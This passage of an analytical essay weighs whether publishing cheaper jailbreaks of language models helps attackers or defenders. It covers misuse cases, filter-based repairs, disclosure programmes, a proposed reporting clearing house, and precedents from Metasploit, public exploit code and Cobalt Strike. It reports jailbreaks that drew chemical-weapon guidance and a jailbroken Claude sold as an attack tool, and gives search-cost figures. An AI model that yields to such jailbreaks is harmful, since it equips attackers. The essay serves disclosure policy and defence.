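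A published speed-up could, however, change when attacks happen. If it helps other people find the same jailbreak, the jailbreak's half-life falls. A fall from 12 months to six shortens an attacker's best wait before using the jailbreak from 13 months to about four and a half. The attacks would come sooner, against less capable models, and developers would learn of the weakness earlier. The essay's claim that some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks rests on an analogy with software exploits, not on direct evidence. The calculation also assumes that attackers plan ahead, which many criminals don't.

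### What is known of real misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about malicious use: whether a system can do something harmful, how well it can do it, and whether anyone uses it that way. Jailbreak research mostly addresses the first two. Evidence on actual use is limited and skewed because people who misuse AI try to hide it.

In some known cases of misuse, the attackers did not need to bypass safeguards. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas after consulting ChatGPT. According to press reports quoted by Brown and colleagues, he asked about things such as the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. In another case, people applying for jobs under false identities used language models at each stage of recruitment, including for cover letters and interview answers.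 More efficient jailbreaks would have made no difference to attackers like these, because a model will answer such requests for anyone.

Timm and colleagues cite further cases in which lone attackers used AI to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used it in combat and daily operations, and states used it for cyberattacks. These cases show that dangerous people use AI models and that some of them have large budgets. They don't show what any of these attackers paid to get past a safeguard, or whether a lower price would have attracted more attackers.

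Developers can see more of how their models are used than outsiders can. Kovacs wrote in SecurityWeek that after a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and said it found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. This is some evidence against widespread abuse, though the review may have missed cases.

The most relevant people are those who looked into a jailbreak, found it too expensive and gave up. They never used the model to commit a crime, so they don't appear in records of attacks, and researchers can't use those records to count them. Researchers might learn more by asking people on criminal forums what they tried and why they stopped.

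### When money is not the tightest limit

An attacker needs enough money, enough skill, an account that stays open and the means to carry out the harm. A cheaper jailbreak enables a new attacker only if that person already has the other three.

Lack of skill probably stops more attackers than cost does on models like Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where a novice could afford the search but might not know how to run it. For attacks on those models, packaged tools matter much more than cheaper computing. Skill also seems to matter more than cost on the strongest models, given how quickly UK AISI's specialists broke systems that FAR.AI's automated search had failed to break.

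When a search needs many requests, detection limits attackers more than cost does. On Grok, FAR.AI tried about 16 random combinations for each universal jailbreak it found and tested each combination with 40 harmful requests in the first round alone, or about 635 requests per jailbreak. If a developer banned every account after 20 such requests, an attacker following the same procedure would go through 32 accounts. An improvement that made each request ten times cheaper would leave that number unchanged, while one that cut the number of requests to a tenth would reduce it to four. If a paper reports only the money saved, readers may be unable to tell which kind of improvement it describes.

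Developers can also tighten detection without changing the price. OpenAI blocks abuse in real time, looks for it again afterward, and is more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk. An attacker may therefore face stronger safeguards after the first few failures than at the start.

For the most destructive crimes, the harmful task itself usually costs more than the jailbreak. If the jailbreak costs *P* and everything else the attacker must buy costs *m*, a tenfold cut in the jailbreak's price makes the crime newly affordable to people with budgets between *P*/10 + *m* and *P* + *m*, a range of 0.9 × *P*. At the average jailbreak price on Gemini, that range is only $250 wide, and few people planning a project that costs tens of thousands of dollars will have a budget within it.

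If the price of a jailbreak falls from $14,000 to $1,400, an attacker has $12,600 more to spend on the rest of the project. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000. At that limit, paying $14,000 for a jailbreak would leave $16,000 for materials and equipment, while paying $1,400 would leave $28,600. If materials and equipment cost $20,000, the novice could afford the project only at the lower jailbreak price.

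Money still can't replace the ability to do the work, but AI models are lowering this barrier too. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices with access to a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. As models make up for more of what novices lack, getting past the safeguards becomes a larger part of the remaining difficulty, so its cost matters more.

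Hacking for profit has different economics because attackers learn at once whether a break-in has worked and can make a lot of money. Wei notes that ransomware alone brings in more than $1 billion a year, and a criminal group with that kind of income can pay $14,000. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are the least likely to need a lower price. Price is most likely to stop people who could use a leading model's help, can't get it from a cheaper model, and have a few thousand dollars rather than a few hundred thousand, but nobody has counted how many such people there are.

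Small savings matter most in crimes that people repeat in bulk for little profit. If a fraudulent message earns one cent on average and costs two cents to write with a jailbroken model, the fraud loses money, but it becomes profitable if the cost falls to a fifth of a cent. However, such messages don't require a leading model, and an open-weight one can write them without a jailbreak.

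## Whether published attacks lead to repairs

A more efficient attack makes models safer only if it finds failures that earlier attacks missed, someone reports them to the developer, the developer can repair them, and the repairs last.

Losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, testers find ten weaknesses, half of the reports reach someone who can act, the developer repairs 60% of those, and half of the repairs hold. The number of lasting repairs is

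10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5,

which leaves 8.5 weaknesses that people know about and can still exploit. A cheaper attack that doubles the finds also doubles the lasting repairs to three, but it leaves 17 known weaknesses open. If every report reached the right person instead, the original ten finds would produce the same three lasting repairs and leave only seven open. Doubling the finds is also a generous assumption, because a more efficient version of a known attack often finds the same weak points again.

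### Patches and filters

A software patch corrects the faulty code, so an attacker needs a different flaw to target anyone who has installed it. A language model has no such code to correct because it learns from examples which requests to refuse. CNAS points out that this training can only approximate the boundary between those requests and acceptable ones. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but some harmful requests will always fall on the acceptable side.

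Developers repair a jailbreak by retraining the model or by training a filter to block similar requests. Both methods lower the success rate of a whole class of attacks, but usually not to zero. Such a repair can be broader than a software patch, since it may stop attacks nobody has reported yet, but it is also less certain to work.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer can block jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The most effective defence was a filter trained on these imitations and on harmless requests. The researchers tested it on new attacks of the same six kinds and on altered versions left out of its training.

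Across GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the filter cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original kinds of attack and 93.6% for the altered versions. Much of this reduction depended on the imitations. Without them, the two groups combined succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the filter had the full set.

A repair like this increases the effort an attack takes, and an efficiency improvement can undo part of that increase. Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all tries, so an attacker needs two on average. If a filter makes success 15 times rarer, as it roughly did for the altered versions, the attacker needs 30 tries. If a release then cuts the effort per try to a tenth, those 30 tries take as much effort as three did before. If the filter had made success 240 times rarer, as it did for the original kinds, the attacker would need 480 tries, which would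 take as much effort as 48 did before.

The experiment probably makes repair look easier than it is. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the attack until it worked. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to evade it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it. Rapid repair, they note, may not be enough where a single answer can cause serious harm. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

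Google is more pessimistic about quick repairs. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the company's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, which excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme is not the right format for problems with a model's content. Google's reason was that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to an August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure by Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

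Both sides could be right about different tasks. Anthropic had a filter for the reported Fable 5 jailbreak within three weeks of the US export ban, so a developer under pressure can block a known technique quickly. Building a model that doesn't keep needing new filters is much harder. That difficulty is a weak reason to reject reports, since developers need examples of failures for the long-term work too.

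Repairs also inconvenience ordinary users, because cautious filters like Fable 5's block some harmless requests. Peng and colleagues' best filter barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but they trained and tested it on requests from the same collection. A developer may eventually decide that another filter would annoy too many customers.

### Whether repairs hold

Even defences that survive long testing can fail against a new method. CNAS reports that by January 2026, no one had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. By the next month, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a stronger automated method of attack.

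Some repairs may not work even against the original attack. In July 2026, a researcher working with Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved after the researcher reported them. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, the researcher later tried one of them again and found that the same prompts worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer reports about it. This is one person's account of one jailbreak, but if it is accurate, the repair failed for some reason other than the difficulty of blocking unseen variants.

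More efficient attacks help catch failures like this, because someone has to rerun old jailbreaks after every update. Suppose a tester tries each of 200 supposedly repaired jailbreaks on 50 requests, at $0.10 a try. One round costs $1,000, or $100 if the attacks become ten times cheaper. A large developer could easily pay either price, but an outside group testing ten models every month would save $108,000 a year.

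### Copies that nobody can repair

A developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker would keep the old one. A filter doesn't help either, because it is a separate program that the attacker can leave out.

An attack on an open-weight model can still lead to some repairs. Companies that offer the model as an online service can put filters around their copies, and the developer can train the next model to resist the attack. But anyone who already has the old weights can use the attack on them indefinitely.

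Speeding up attacks on open-weight models may not matter much, since *State of Jailbreaks* reports that these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. It is more worrying when a method that researchers develop on an open-weight model also works on stronger commercial models. In that case, the commercial developers are the ones who need to hear about it.

### Who accepts a report

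Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In August 2026, the options they described were as follows.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report could go | What the finder could expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, hacking | An open programme for Fable 5 | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder may publish after agreeing the timing and may tell other developers |
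| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | A feedback button and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
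| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No set procedure |
| Meta | No route, as its programme excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable |

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The confidentiality terms may also prevent a researcher who submits a jailbreak to one company's bounty programme from warning other companies whose models it works on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a researcher shouldn't publish a dangerous prompt before the developer fixes the weakness. They object to terms that continue after the fix, because the public then can't learn how serious the weakness was or how long the developer took to fix it.

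The two companies with bounty programmes also grade the reports they receive against criteria that the researcher can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers have another, legal reason to play reports down or ignore them. If a developer acknowledges a serious jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, victims could cite the record as evidence of negligence. This is speculation about motives, since no developer has said it ignores reports for this reason.

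Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from a system that credits and pays finders, but the restrictions they quote come from the companies' own terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute also thought bounty programmes could help.

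People who report a more efficient version of a known attack may be rewarded less than those who report other issues. Under its published bounty rules, Google (2023) paid no reward for issues it already knew about. This sensibly avoids paying twice, but someone who has made a known attack a hundred times more efficient has little to gain except the credit from publishing it.

### Too many reports

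A more efficient way to find failures can also produce more reports than developers can check. AI has already caused this problem for bounty programmes covering ordinary software. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared reward programme, had temporarily stopped accepting submissions because of AI-generated reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a similar influx.

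The same could happen with jailbreaks. If a tool finds 1,000 working prompts that all exploit one weakness, the developer needs only one report with a few good examples. Researchers who release a faster attack could reduce the burden on developers by also releasing a way to group its results by weakness.

### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with each other. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would:

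- accept reports about any developer's model, after checking who the reporter is
- grade each jailbreak against one standard
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to make repairs before the finder can publish
- pay and credit the finder, and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take

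Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has worked with finders and companies to get software flaws repaired since 1988. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed delay.

The clearing house would need some changes to handle jailbreaks. A software company can usually say when it has fixed a flaw, but an AI developer may only be able to say that an attack now works 1% of the time. The clearing house would have to decide what counts as a repair, perhaps by testing both the original attack and variants the developer hasn't seen. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and governments would want to steal.

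Some of the systems needed to turn published attacks into repairs already exist. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, then built one meant to connect them. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to publish it, although the people who handle reports consider this critical for deciding what to fix first. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

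FLARE-AI requires six pieces of information and produces a machine-readable report. The finder can keep the report or send it to several developers, government agencies and databases at once. By default, the system doesn't store reports, so it doesn't create a central collection that someone could steal.

Reports can also go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an identifier in the public catalogue that software companies already use, so that businesses using the model learn about it too.

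FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, was still a demonstration at its launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The team that built it consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also can't make AI developers act on the reports they receive.

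### Changes since August

Finders have more ways to earn money than they did in August. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In November, OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty programme to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Larger rewards may attract more finders, but they don't by themselves let anyone publish or warn other developers.

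SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has also hired a head of vulnerability disclosure. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before Anthropic discloses a flaw in another company's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for less serious ones. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, writes that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

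These deadlines apply to software flaws that Anthropic reports to others, not to jailbreaks that others report to Anthropic. The reasoning probably applies to jailbreaks too, since automated searches can also rediscover them. But a fixed deadline is harder to justify for a jailbreak, because the developer may do everything it can in 30 days and still have only a partial repair.

### When the developer knows and hasn't acted

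Suppose a developer hasn't repaired a reported jailbreak, and someone finds a way to run it at a tenth of the cost. The developer already knows about the weakness, so publishing the cheaper method can help defenders mainly by making the repair more urgent.

Developers have limited staff, so they may put off repairing a jailbreak that costs $14,000 but not one that costs $1,400. Customers and regulators also learn about the problem from publication and can put pressure on the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure is why Anthropic opened a channel for hacking jailbreaks but not for weapons-related ones. Publication is easiest to defend when a developer could make a repair but has ignored private reports for months, as SpaceXAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's.

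The Fable 5 dispute supports only part of this argument. Anthropic repaired the jailbreak after the US government intervened, but officials had heard about it from researchers, and no one had published a working attack. A researcher who finds a way to speed up a jailbreak could likewise show it to the developer and a government agency, then publish how much faster the attack is without publishing the method.

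The opposing argument is that a developer who ignored a private report may also ignore a public one, while attackers will not. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone running such a business has good reason to adopt a more efficient method and pass it on to customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Both cases involve people who could use a published speed-up while a weakness remains unfixed, though neither shows that one led to an attack.

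A simple calculation shows how much faster the repair would have to be. Let *w* be the number of months until the developer would repair the weakness anyway, *a* the number of attacks a month before publication, and *s* the extra attacks a month that the speed-up makes possible. If publication brings the repair forward by *r* months, the total number of attacks changes from *aw* to (*a* + *s*)(*w* − *r*). Publication reduces the total only if

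*r* > *w* × *s*/(*a* + *s*).

If a repair would otherwise take a year and there are ten attacks a month, publishing a speed-up that adds five attacks a month reduces the total number of attacks only if the repair comes more than four months sooner. If the speed-up adds 30 attacks a month, the repair has to come more than nine months sooner. This assumes that the repair stops every attack. If it stops only some, the speed-up keeps helping attackers afterwards, and downloaded copies of open-weight models never get the repair. But if attackers would soon have found the speed-up themselves, publication is responsible for fewer of the extra attacks.

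Developers could estimate *a* and *s* by counting attempts to use a jailbreak before and after someone publishes a faster version. The clearing house's statistics on repair times would help estimate *w* and *r*. But comparing published and unpublished speed-ups could mislead, because researchers may be most likely to publish when a developer is already slow to make repairs. Publication would then appear to delay repairs. For low-severity jailbreaks, the clearing house could avoid this bias by randomly choosing whether the finder may publish after 30 or 90 days, then comparing repair times and the number of attacks between the two groups.

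## What public exploit code and penetration-testing software did to attacks

People in software security have decades of experience with tools that make known attacks easier. Penetration testers and criminals both want these tools so that they don't have to write every attack themselves. Two of them, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, have been around long enough for researchers to measure some of what attackers did with them.

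### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit, now owned by the security company Rapid7, is a free, open-source collection of ready-made exploits. The user picks an exploit, a target and what should happen after the break-in, and the program carries out the attack. When Metasploit appeared in late 2003, commercial products such as Core Impact and Canvas already did this, and Metasploit made it available to people who couldn't afford them.

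Cobalt Strike, a commercial product dating from 2012, lets testers imitate what a real intruder would do after breaking into a company's network. They remotely control the machines they have taken over, so that the company can see whether its staff notice. The software company Fortra has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020.

A new Metasploit module for a known flaw is the closest precedent for a more efficient version of a known jailbreak. In both cases the weakness is public, skilled people can already exploit it, and the release lets everyone else exploit it with less time and skill. The first working exploit for a flaw is a looser precedent, because most attackers have only a description of the flaw until that exploit appears. Exploits are little help in judging jailbreaks that save computing power, since running an exploit takes almost no computing power anyway.

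### Fifteen times more exploitation

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2021 report, compared attacks on flaws with and without public exploit code. Kenna sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned the research firm Cyentia Institute to do the analysis. The data covered 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. They included repair records for 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, and attacks detected by the security company Fortinet and others.

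Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% both had public code and were exploited. Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3/6.5), compared with about 2.6% of those without (2.4/93.5).

Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code were exploited nearly 15 times as much on average, across six times as many organisations. A third of the exploited flaws had public code, so that third must have accounted for about nine-tenths of all the exploitation detected.

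Attackers often managed without public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out that some kinds of attack don't need any. To allow for this, the analysts repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine. The difference rose to a factor of nearly 30.

People who publish exploits can reply that no attacks were detected on 80% of the flaws with public exploit code. Most publications apparently led to no attacks, while a few preceded an enormous number, which favours judging releases one at a time.

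### Code for the flaws attackers want

The 15-fold difference doesn't show that public code caused the extra attacks, because people tend to write exploits for flaws that attackers would want anyway. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026), Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write exploits. One of them, like criminals, preferred products with many users, reasoning that these were more likely to offer an easy target.

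To see how far this alone could distort the comparison, suppose attackers exploit 1,000 flaws and public code makes no difference to them.

| | Attacks on each flaw | Flaws with public code | Flaws without public code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely used software | 150 | 80 | 20 |
| Obscure software | 5 | 20 | 880 |

The flaws with public code average 121 attacks each and the others about 8.2, a ratio of nearly 15. Selection could therefore explain all of Kenna's result, though it would be surprising if free working code had no effect. Comparing only flaws that let attackers run programs makes the two groups more alike in seriousness, but not in how many people use the software.

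A comparison between software makers also suggests that factors other than public exploit code strongly affect whether attackers exploit a flaw. Kenna Security found only a loose relationship between the share of a maker's flaws that had public code and the share that attackers exploited. Attackers exploited Adobe's flaws far more often than any other maker's, but Drupal's and Apple's were the most likely to have public code.

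Jailbreak statistics would have the same bias. Researchers mostly try to improve attacks that already work, on models that people want to use. If criminals mainly used published jailbreaks, publication might have caused the misuse, or researchers and criminals might both have picked the best methods.

### Code that comes before the patch

Kenna's other main finding was that exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) when exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. This figure is the average distance between two curves of cumulative exploitation, not the delay before the first attack. It grows with the length of the study because the curves keep moving apart. An earlier report in the series, with less data, put it at 47 days.

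Selection is a smaller problem here because every flaw in the comparison has public code, but it is still a problem. Someone may publish code before a patch exists because attackers are already using the flaw, in which case the early attacks led to the early code.

One of Cyentia Institute's own researchers raised a more charitable explanation in *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?*. Security companies use exploit code to write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. Perhaps attackers had been exploiting these flaws all along, and public code only allowed defenders to detect the attacks.

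For the 2021 report, the analysts tested this charitable explanation. For 17% of flaws, someone detected exploitation on the day the signature was released, which fits the explanation. But less than 0.2% of all exploitation occurred on that first day, and the analysts took the absence of a spike as evidence against it. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code preceded the patch, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

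The result about late signatures is the better evidence of the two. If attackers had been active at a steady rate throughout the two years the chart covers, each day would contain 1/730 of their activity, or about 0.14%. We would therefore expect a first-day share below 0.2% even if the attacks had started long before the signature.

Neither test addresses the 15-fold difference. If flaws without public code are less likely to have a good signature, defenders miss more of the attacks on them, and the true difference is smaller than the one Kenna measured.

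The analysts also checked whether early publication made defenders act faster, and it did not appear to. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days for the rest. However, these figures measure how quickly customers installed a fix, so they can't show whether publication pushed the software's maker to write one.

Kenna Security concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that the same might be true of releasing them at all. The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good, but the second depends mainly on the 15-fold comparison, which is much weaker evidence.

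### Who used Metasploit's new exploits

Comparing attacks just before a release with attacks just after it is a better way to find out what the release does. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) did this in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, using nearly four years of records from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. The honeypots were at about 50 sites in 30 countries, with three at each site.

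Ramirez-Silva and Dacier were looking for "script kiddies", people with little skill who run attacks that others have written. They expected use of a new exploit to rise as word spread, peak, and then fade over several days or weeks.

First they had to distinguish Metasploit's attacks from all the others. They ran its exploits against copies of the decoys in a laboratory and made about 4,000 recordings of the attacks. They then searched the honeypot records, which contained about 150,000 clusters of attacking machines that had behaved in nearly the same way. About 19,000 clusters matched a recording.

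Many of these matches were coincidences, because unrelated attacks can look alike from outside. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore kept only the clusters that were busiest within five days of the exploit's release (700 clusters) or of a later Metasploit release (about 1,300), plus another 80 that first appeared within two days of a release.

These roughly 2,080 clusters are about 1.4% of the total, and the number of attacks was small. Surprisingly, attackers used new exploits almost immediately and stopped using them after a day or two, and a few attacks came before the official release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that the users were mostly organised people, rather than novices, and that they watched for new releases and probably already controlled many machines.

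The method of choosing clusters accounts for part of this result. A wave of novices that peaked two weeks after a release would have failed the five-day rule, and most of it would have been left out. Some of the attacks before a release may also have been unrelated to Metasploit. The burst on the day before came from one exploit, when nearly 230 machines, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked decoys at only two sites. These simple decoys could detect only attackers who tried machines across the internet, not those who targeted a particular victim.

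So the study is fairly good evidence that capable attackers rushed to use new exploits, but poor evidence that novices didn't use them. It still complicates the usual worry about packaged tools, because a package can increase the number of attacks without creating new attackers when people who could have written the exploit themselves use it to save time. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks, and a study that counted only newcomers would miss it.

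### React2Shell

Attackers have become much faster since 2007. React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites run on, let anyone take over a vulnerable server without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10. Meta disclosed the flaw carefully. According to Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery*, the company had worked on a fix with cloud providers before the announcement.

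| Date in 2025 | Release | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 3 | Meta announces the flaw and a patch is available | Scanning and attempted break-ins begin within hours |
| December 4 | A working exploit is public | Attacks continue |
| December 5 | The flaw's finder publishes an exploit, and a Metasploit module is available | The US government lists the flaw as one that attackers are using |

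Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) gives the dates of the exploits and of the government listing, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes the first attacks. Datadog Security Labs noted that code had also appeared a few hours after the announcement but did not work, and that people had visibly used AI to write some early attempts.

Attackers evidently didn't wait for working public code. They didn't need to, because a patch shows which part of a program has changed, and a skilled reader can work backwards from that to the flaw. But an attempted break-in may not succeed. Techzine reports that Amazon's researchers were worried by how quickly Chinese state hackers had used public exploits, and some of those exploits may have been the broken ones.

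According to *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026), when the company Darktrace set up a honeypot to watch for React2Shell attacks, the first one arrived in less than two minutes. It is impossible to say how much of that traffic was due to the public exploits. The Metasploit module, the closest parallel here to a more efficient jailbreak, came out about a day after the first working exploit code, when the rush of attacks had already begun.

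React2Shell was not unusual in this respect. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), the security company Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploitation in its latest data was minus seven days, which means that attackers often started before there was a patch.

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 starts from the React2Shell attacks and argues for continuing to publish exploits. Well-funded attackers write their own, he says, so secrecy mostly leaves defenders unable to test their protection. Defenders can also give a published exploit to an AI model and get rules for detecting it within seconds. McKee admits that public code lets unskilled people attack too, but considers this less dangerous than attacks that defenders can't study. Rapid7 owns Metasploit, though his argument doesn't depend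 on that.

Part of McKee's argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A company that repairs a model on its own servers doesn't release a patch, so attackers can't compare the old version with the new one to find the weakness. They have fewer ways to learn about it on their own, so a publication is more useful to them.

The use of exploits for testing carries over better to jailbreaks. In JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a researcher who builds defences calls a full exploit an ideal test of whether a flaw is still open, and one that many defenders lack the skill to write. A successful exploit shows that the flaw is open, but an exploit can fail for other reasons while the flaw remains. A jailbreak that stops working is equally weak evidence that the flaw has been fixed.

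### Why people publish exploits

The 16 people whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed wrote exploits to get flaws fixed, to prove their skill or advance their careers, and because they enjoyed it. One said the most fun was writing an exploit that was ready to use in a real attack. Another didn't count code as a proof of concept unless anyone could run it and get the same result. Taking pride in thorough work therefore also makes the exploit more dangerous.

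Some accepted this by treating an exploit as a neutral tool, like a knife, whose maker isn't responsible for how it's used. Others had changed their habits. One had helped write a full exploit that got into the wrong hands, after which several organisations suffered attacks, and had avoided such work since.

Most limited the risk in some way. Several waited for a patch, then a few more months so that people could install it. One held back attack-ready code for a year or two. Another sent full exploits to a national agency but didn't publish them. Another rarely gave working code even to the company responsible, because they had heard of exploits appearing online days after researchers submitted them.

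Companies' behavior seems to have influenced these decisions most. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft without result, then put the code online, and a patch arrived three days later. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes the benefit that Kenna's figures on installation couldn't measure.

Al Alsadi and colleagues checked the participants' accounts against public records where they could. Interviews with sixteen volunteers, all men, can show what kinds of reasons people have for publishing exploits but not how common each reason is. People who publish exploits recklessly may also be less willing to talk about it.

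A jailbreak researcher could take most of these precautions. Describing a faster method without releasing the code works as well for jailbreaks as for exploits, although it probably delays attackers less than it used to. Several participants already used AI to get started on an exploit, and today's models are much better at rebuilding a program from a description. Waiting for a patch before publishing is harder, because developers may never be able to patch a jailbreak completely.

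### What happened to Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a test of the opposite policy. Its maker, Fortra, tries to keep the attack tool away from criminals by vetting customers before selling to them and restricting how they may use it. Criminals got it anyway by stealing older versions and removing the copy protection. Vetting new customers could not stop criminals from using these "cracked" copies once they were circulating.

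Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reports that criminals used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike in attacks on the government of Costa Rica and on Ireland's health service. Ransomware families associated with the copies were involved in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries, and some of these attacks delayed patients' chemotherapy. Hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies. Attackers clearly found Cobalt Strike useful enough to steal, but these cases don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

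It attracted attackers partly because it was a real security product. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it helps them avoid detection, and that a company's security staff can find it hard to tell a criminal's copy from one their own testers are using.

The response began on March 31, 2023, when a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings, to act against the servers that criminals used to control cracked copies. Their case rested partly on copyright. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline.

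Police in several countries had been investigating criminal abuse of Cobalt Strike since 2021. In one week in June 2024, they reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of these were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024).

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The average time between detecting a server and shutting it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

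Fortra has an obvious interest in that 80% figure, but other companies' counts also show a decline, though a later and less steady one. Recorded Future (2025) found that Cobalt Strike made up two-thirds of the control servers for tools of this kind in 2024. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* put the share at about half for 2025, but the company had started to track more tools, which alone would lower the share. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the program Cobalt Strike installs on victims' machines fell to fourth place among the malware in its investigations, after five years in first.

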